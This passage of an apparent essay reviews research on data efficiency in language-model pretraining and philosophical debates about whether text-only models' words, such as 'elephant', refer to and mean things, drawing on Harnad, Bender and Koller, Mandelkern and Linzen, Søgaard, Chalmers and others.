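| Method | Reduction in data needed |
|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay, model with 1.4 billion weights | 2.1 times |
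| The same approach with unlimited size (estimated) | 2.3 times |
| Five models with 1.4 billion weights each | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited size and number of models (estimated) | 5.2 times |
| Eight models, further training on maths | 17.5 times |

The researchers tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect similar savings at larger scales. A single small model trained partly on text from eight others kept 83 per cent of the benefit, so users would not have to run many models at once.

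The saving in maths data is less general than it looks. The researchers started with Llama 3.2 3B, which was already fully pretrained. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of maths text did slightly better together than one copy trained on 73 billion tokens with standard settings. Better settings might have improved the single copy too.

Another approach is to generate new text from existing text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts by finding pairs of related documents. A model learns to write one document in each pair from the other, then produces new documents for training. An article on elephant migration might lead to another from a farmer's point of view. In training runs of up to a trillion tokens, this gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that researchers got from 20 times as much original text. Each additional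 document helps less than the one before, so this gain isn't equivalent to having 12 times as much text.

Gülbahar and colleagues changed the network instead. Their model passes each token through the same layers many times, so it can do more calculation without adding weights that could store accidental details. Trained on 10 million words, it averaged 46.2 on three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best standard model. *Loop Before You Leap* also found a benefit from reusing layers, both with and without images.

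*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a more radical change: training enormous models on small, varied and carefully chosen collections of text, with very large changes to the weights at each step. Such a model might perform badly for most of its training and remember few details, but eventually learn more general rules. This would fit how people forget most of what they read and still generalise well. The idea is still speculation, although the essay describes how researchers could test it.

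Every method with a measured saving uses more computation to get more from each document. None depends on connecting words to the senses.

### Is something fundamental missing?

In 2026, Patel and Knoche drew very different conclusions from much of the same evidence. Patel thinks models have improved mainly because companies have given them more and better data, with little progress in how much they learn from each example. Patel's evidence is that freely available models are only about four months behind the best private ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't easily copy secret training methods. This evidence is indirect, because methods also spread when researchers publish them or move between companies.

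Knoche thinks that most of the gap in data comes from unfair comparisons and from choices that made sense while text was easy to get. Knoche suggests that systems that learn to simulate their surroundings and then practise inside the simulation could help close the rest. One such system, EfficientZero V2, beat the average human score on a standard set of video games after the equivalent of two hours of play, but it did badly at several games that require long exploration.

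Byrnes objects to counting only the two hours. If a system also needs an enormous amount of imagined practice, a comparison with people should include that practice, because it is part of how the system learns. People can rehearse things in their heads too, but they usually have to stop paying attention to the world to do it. The same objection applies to training a model repeatedly on the same text. Repetition reduces the number of documents needed, which is useful to a company that has run out of them, but it doesn't make the model learn faster in the sense that a child does.

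Their clearest disagreement is about driving. Byrnes argues that no existing general method could learn to drive a real car in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and reading. If there were one, he says, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they do now. Knoche thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would be too big for the computer in a car, which Knoche sees as one reason nobody has built it.

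Knoche and Byrnes disagree less than this suggests. Knoche agrees that some ideas are still missing but expects them to resemble current methods, while Byrnes expects a very different kind of algorithm. Byrnes also accepts that a brain could in principle be like a gigantic language model that learns quickly because of its size, though he thinks the evidence from neuroscience is against it. The scaling law is also evidence against the simplest version of that idea, because making the model larger does not change the data term.

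Knoche gives the senses a substantial role, while Patel and Byrnes do not, and this is the difference that matters for the elephant argument. The evidence from blind people favours Patel and Byrnes on sight, but Knoche's account could still be true in a weaker form, in which a modest amount of touch, movement and sound is enough to prepare a child for words.

### What does the extra text buy?

A model can learn the basics of a common concept from far fewer than trillions of words. Landauer and Dumais's model learned to choose synonyms after training on 4.6 million words, and Zhuang and colleagues' small models had learned a good deal about the features of familiar things after 32 million. If elephants are mentioned ten times per million words, a text of 100 million words contains 1,000 mentions, which is probably enough for a model to learn that an elephant is a large animal with a trunk.

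That much text is not enough for a model to do everything a twelve-year-old can do with the concept. Models trained on so little text still can't reliably learn from a prompt. With more text, models also learn obscure facts and additional languages, and get practice at specialised tasks. Companies then add the expert examples and repeated attempts that Patel describes, which train a model to use what it has learned to write a contract or fix a program. No one has measured how much of the total goes to each of these uses, and the same sentence about elephants can contribute to several of them.

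The savings researchers have demonstrated are useful but small compared with the gap in data. If the fivefold reduction that Kim and colleagues estimate also applied to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model would need 5 trillion words instead of 25 trillion, still 50,000 times what a twelve-year-old has heard. We can't also apply the seven- to ninefold saving from unlimited model size, because the fivefold estimate already assumes unlimited size.

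To find out how much of the remaining gap is due to breadth, researchers would have to train a model that knows only what a twelve-year-old knows and uses that knowledge equally well, then measure how much text it needed. Models in the BabyLM Challenge train on about as many words as a twelve-year-old has encountered, but they don't yet match a twelve-year-old's abilities.

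## Does it matter for understanding how a concept was learned?

According to step 3 of the elephant argument, a model and a child acquire the concept of an elephant in different ways. Even if the two came to give the same answers to every question about elephants, some philosophers would deny that the model means elephants by "elephant", because of how it learned the word. Others would consider only what the model can now do with the word.

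Two cases help separate these views. In the first, a woman called Nora has read a lot about elephants but has never seen, heard or touched one, or even seen a picture of one. Her experience is otherwise ordinary, so she knows what grey looks like and what a nose is. The second case is a model trained only on text.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can understand language from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, about half of whom thought that text alone could give a model more than a trivial understanding of language. At a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, LeCun and Lake argued that language models need grounding in the senses. The psychologist Gary Lupyan, who co-wrote the letter on word vectors and blind people's knowledge of animals, and the philosopher David Chalmers argued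 that they do not.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have any meaning of their own. He argued that a program's symbols, like the words in a book, mean something only because people interpret them, whereas a person's thoughts have meaning without an interpreter. He built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters.

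Harnad's example is a person who must learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on their experience of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

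His solution was to connect some words to the senses. A learner sees horses, picks out the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. The learner does the same for "stripes". After that, the description "a horse with stripes" is enough to connect "zebra" to the world, and the learner could recognise a zebra at first sight.

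Nora can learn "elephant" this way because her senses have already given meaning to "grey", "large" and "nose". A text-only model has no such words to start from. Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might provide the missing connection by learning from sensory input, which a text-only network doesn't receive.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar argument to language models. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between these forms and what speakers use them to convey, which always concerns something outside language. A language model trains only on form. Their argument depends on the premise that no amount of form contains enough information to learn this relation. If that premise is true, such a model cannot learn meaning.

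Bender and Koller illustrate the premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things. But when a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it cannot connect the words to bears and sticks. They gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

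The octopus story makes two claims, and later language models have weakened the one about behaviour. By 2023, they often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. This doesn't cleanly refute the claim, because Bender and Koller accept that some kinds of training go beyond form, such as training on pictures or on sets of questions that mark how sentences are related, and commercial models have had training of this kind. But a defender of the argument can no longer rely on the octopus's answers to show that it doesn't understand.

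The other claim is that even perfect advice from the octopus would not be *about* bears. No test of its answers could confirm or refute this, so whether it is true depends on what meaning is.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. We understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such accordions exist. We also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one, such as a stamp made of glass or one bigger than a house. We know that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

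On this view, a concept gets most of its meaning from its role, which is its relations to other concepts such as "payment" and "letter". A model can learn these roles from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produces those movements. They add that a researcher can tell what a concept means in a model only by examining how the model's internal states relate to one another, not from its training data.

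Nora and the model could therefore both have a concept of an elephant, and each could lack parts of it. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, and say that reference matters for some concepts and not for others. In their view, the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut, much as people had an incomplete concept of water before anyone knew it was H₂O.

"Elephant" is a harder case for this theory than "postage stamp", because people decide what counts as a stamp by how they use it, but they don't decide what counts as an elephant. Imagine animals on a distant planet that fit every description of elephants ever written but have a separate evolutionary history. They would fit Nora's concept as well as real elephants do, yet her word "elephant" refers only to the animals on Earth. Something besides the role must therefore determine which animals she is talking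 about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same point in the 1970s with a planet whose "water" looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition.

### Borrowing a word from people who have seen elephants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that whether a word refers to something depends on the word's history. They describe ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks mean nothing, but when Luke, a student who has just read that sentence in an article, sends it to a friend, he makes a statement about the mathematician Peano. The statement is false, because the logician Kurt Gödel proved the result.

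Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong. His use of the name still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to the man. Philosophers call this view externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head. Reference can also depend on experts. Many people who say "beech" and "elm" could not tell the trees apart, but each word refers to the trees that experts use it for.

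Externalism sets a much lower bar for Nora than Harnad does. Her word "elephant" would refer to elephants even if she had read only one sentence about them and it was wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the same may be true of a language model. Its training text came from people whose use of "elephant" traces back to elephants, and this history connects the word to the animals whether or not the model can detect the connection. The premise about form would then be irrelevant, because the model receives words with this history, not just shapes.

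To make this intuitive, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write fluent messages like "Get me out of here!", most people would presumably accept that he was referring to things outside the chamber.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. The main difficulty is determining whether a model belongs to a community of speakers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that, according to Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, a speaker who borrows a word must intend to use it for the same thing others do. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that this intention need not be sophisticated, since young children refer to things without any idea of a speech community. They leave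 open whether a model can have even such a simple intention. Izzy's case doesn't help settle this, because a person who asks to leave a chamber clearly has intentions.

### What training might add

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five meanings of "grounding". A word's representation might be connected to sensory representations, to other words, to a store of facts, to an understanding that two speakers share, or to the thing the word refers to. They argue that only the last, which they call referential grounding, gives a representation meaning of its own. Connecting the word "elephant" to a system's internal picture of an elephant doesn't explain how the picture comes to be about elephants, because the picture is also a representation. The typed scene notes in the CHILDES experiment are representations too, so connecting words to them leaves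 the same question open.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories of how brain states represent things to set two conditions for representation. First, the representation must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Language models meet this condition indirectly, because they learn from text that was shaped by people's dealings with the things they write about, such as elephants. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, thanks to others.

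The second condition is that learning or selection must have given the representation the function of being accurate, so that it can be wrong. A brain cell whose function is to signal edges is in error if it signals one where there is none. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke has no such function. Pretraining doesn't obviously provide this function. If the training text contains "Elephants lay eggs", then "eggs" is the right prediction. But when people later rate a model's answers for truthfulness, "eggs" counts as a mistake because elephants don't lay eggs. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this kind of feedback can ground a model's words in the world. They suggest more tentatively that examples in a prompt can sometimes do the same.

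Training on pictures is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, is a worse candidate for it than a text-only chatbot trained on human ratings, because nothing in CLIP's training rewards it for being right about the world.

The second condition is the weaker part of their case. Raters can reward only what they believe, so a rater who thinks elephants are afraid of mice will reward a model for agreeing. The model could equally well be learning to satisfy its raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the model's function matters, not how often the model fulfils it. That answers the worry about errors, but it doesn't settle which of the two functions the model has acquired. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

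*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière had deliberately set understanding aside. Cells that detect edges represent them without understanding anything, and a model's vectors might represent elephants in the same way.

### Matching words to pictures by their pattern

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) defends another way for a model's words to refer to things. He argues that the relations between the words can resemble the relations between the things closely enough to show which word goes with which thing.

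For example, suppose that in a model's latent space "elephant" is 2 units from "rhino" and 7 from "canary", and "rhino" is 8 from "canary". A separate network has sorted unlabelled photographs into three groups. Group A is 7 units from B and 2 from C, and B is 8 from C. Only one of the six ways to pair the words with the groups preserves all three distances, and it makes A the elephants, B the canaries and C the rhinos.

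Real spaces also match, though much less exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a comparison of 12 text-only language models with 14 networks trained only on images, in which the two kinds of space had similar structures and larger networks tended to be more alike. Søgaard also points to programs that learn to translate from separate texts in each language, without a dictionary. Bender and Koller had written that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding.

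The evidence weakens the premise about form. Text contains information about how things in the world are related, as the map of American states in word vectors also showed. In favourable cases, this information can help pair words with pictures. A philosophical objection from the 1920s is that matching structures are too easy to find to establish meaning. Søgaard replies that this match is not trivial, because the distances in a model are fixed and the model uses them to make its predictions.

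But twin elephants would match the pattern as well as real ones do. Søgaard calls the connection between a model's words and some other representation of the world "weak" reference, as distinct from reference to the world itself. He favours a mixed theory, in which structure usually fixes the meaning of words such as "red", while names depend more on the history of who has used them for whom. "Elephant" seems to need both, because structure can supply what elephants are like but history is needed to exclude the twins.

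### Where the theories disagree

Søgaard sorts the debate into five standard positions. Models may have no meaning, or only meaning made up of relations between words. They may refer to things through structure, through the history of their words, or only after learning from people's feedback. The table applies these positions, along with Harnad's theory and Søgaard's mixed theory, to the two cases.

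| Theory | Does Nora mean elephants? | Does a text-only model? | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form is not enough (Bender and Koller) | Yes, she learned language with other people | No | History |
| Words need the senses (Harnad) | Yes, through words such as "grey" | No | Present abilities, including recognition by the senses |
| Role among concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | Yes, with gaps | Largely, if it has learned the role | Present organisation |
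| Borrowed reference (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Yes | Yes, if it belongs to a community of speakers | History |
| Learned function (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Yes | Yes after feedback on truthfulness, otherwise only in limited cases | History |
| Structure and history (Søgaard) | Yes | Yes, at least weakly | Both |

On every theory, Nora means elephants, so learning about elephants only from text is no obstacle to meaning them. The theories differ on whether a learner can get *all* its concepts from text.

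Søgaard objects that theories that make reference depend on feedback have absurd consequences. Suppose a developer tries to improve a model with human ratings, but the model is already so good that its weights don't change. Coelho Mollo and Millière would seem to have to say that only the later version refers to elephants, even though it is identical to the earlier one. If people then copied both versions, some copies would refer to elephants and others with identical weights would not.

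An externalist can accept that two identical models could refer to different things. Two banknotes can be physically identical although one is counterfeit, and externalists hold that identical speakers on Earth and on Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth refer to different liquids when they say "water". But both of those speakers refer to something. It's harder to believe that one of two identical models refers to elephants and the other to nothing, only because one had a training session that left it unchanged.

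The example also shows that a model's learning history makes little practical difference in itself. The two copies would give the same advice about feeding an elephant, so a zookeeper would have no reason to prefer one of them. The history matters to the zookeeper as evidence, because it can suggest where a model will go wrong. For example, someone who knows that a model learned a fact in only one order has a reason to test whether it can state the fact in the other.

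### A thinker without senses

Nora, Luke and Harnad's learner all have senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether anything could think without ever having had them. One argument against language models assumes that nothing could:

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise. He begins with the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, so that he perceives nothing. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. Because the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, Chalmers instead imagines a "pure thinker", which has never had any senses and cannot form mental images.

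Such a being might start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers argues that if we can easily conceive of something, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a reason not to. One reason he considers is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. He finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Even if the theory were true of people, it would not follow that it is true of every possible thinker.

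Chalmers calls this a brisk overview and not a decisive argument. Someone might still discover that thought depends on the senses in some hidden way. He also thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses, including the sense of their own body, would never develop thought. His conclusion is about what is possible in principle, so it doesn't show that training a network on text would produce a thinker.

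A pure thinker could not think about elephants as we do, because nothing would connect it to them. At most, it could form an abstract description that elephants happened to fit. Chalmers therefore also considers a "pure thinker/talker", which receives and produces text but has no other contact with the world. It could learn to think about Barack Obama by reading that he was president and comes from Hawaii, much as people learn about strangers from newspapers. It could learn to think about elephants the same way, and the community's use of the word "elephant" would determine which animals it was thinking about.

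The thinker/talker's understanding of "grey" would remain partial. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. Mary can use "red" correctly and reason about red, but she lacks the concept people get from seeing it. The thinker/talker would have similar gaps in its understanding of an elephant's trumpeting, of how its skin feels and perhaps of its size, since Chalmers thinks part of our concept of space depends on perception. Any such gaps in Nora's understanding are smaller, because she can draw on her experience of other sounds, surfaces and animals.

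Chalmers says he has answered one argument against thought in language models, but he does not claim that they are thinker/talkers. He does not address other arguments, including those that they lack consciousness or any intention to communicate.

### Having a concept and having an experience

When Mary leaves her room and sees something red, she has a new experience and gains a new concept. Chalmers doubts that this would let her answer any question she couldn't answer before, provided she was a perfect reasoner who had already drawn every conclusion from what she knew. The experience might well help an ordinary person answer new questions.

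Similarly, on her first visit to a zoo, Nora would find out what it is like to stand near an elephant, but she would already know what elephants are and be able to talk about them. A newborn at the same zoo might have a vivid experience of the elephant without having the concept. We can test whether a learner has the concept by asking them to sort animals, infer their properties or combine ideas in new ways, but success does not show what, if anything, the learner experiences.

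These theories mostly treat meaning and consciousness as separate questions. Harnad writes that even if a system could recognise and describe everything its symbols refer to, that would not guarantee subjective meaning, although he thinks we could not hope to get closer. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn against inferring that a system is conscious because its states have meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that intending to refer to something might require consciousness, and leave the question open.

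Chalmers imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, with an experience of thinking but none of seeing or hearing. He says his argument would also work if a being could think without being conscious. Models that process images might have sensory experiences that text-only models lack, but he considers this far from obvious, partly because it depends on whether language models are conscious.

*I, Large Language Model* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies Searle's Chinese room argument to consciousness. It argues that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and therefore not enough to establish that a system is conscious. The argument is about what counts as evidence of consciousness, so it leaves open whether a system that manipulates symbols could be conscious for some other reason.

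Moral status is a separate question. Harnad, Chalmers, Mandelkern and Linzen, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not argue that a model would deserve moral consideration because its words referred to elephants, or that it would not deserve it if they didn't.
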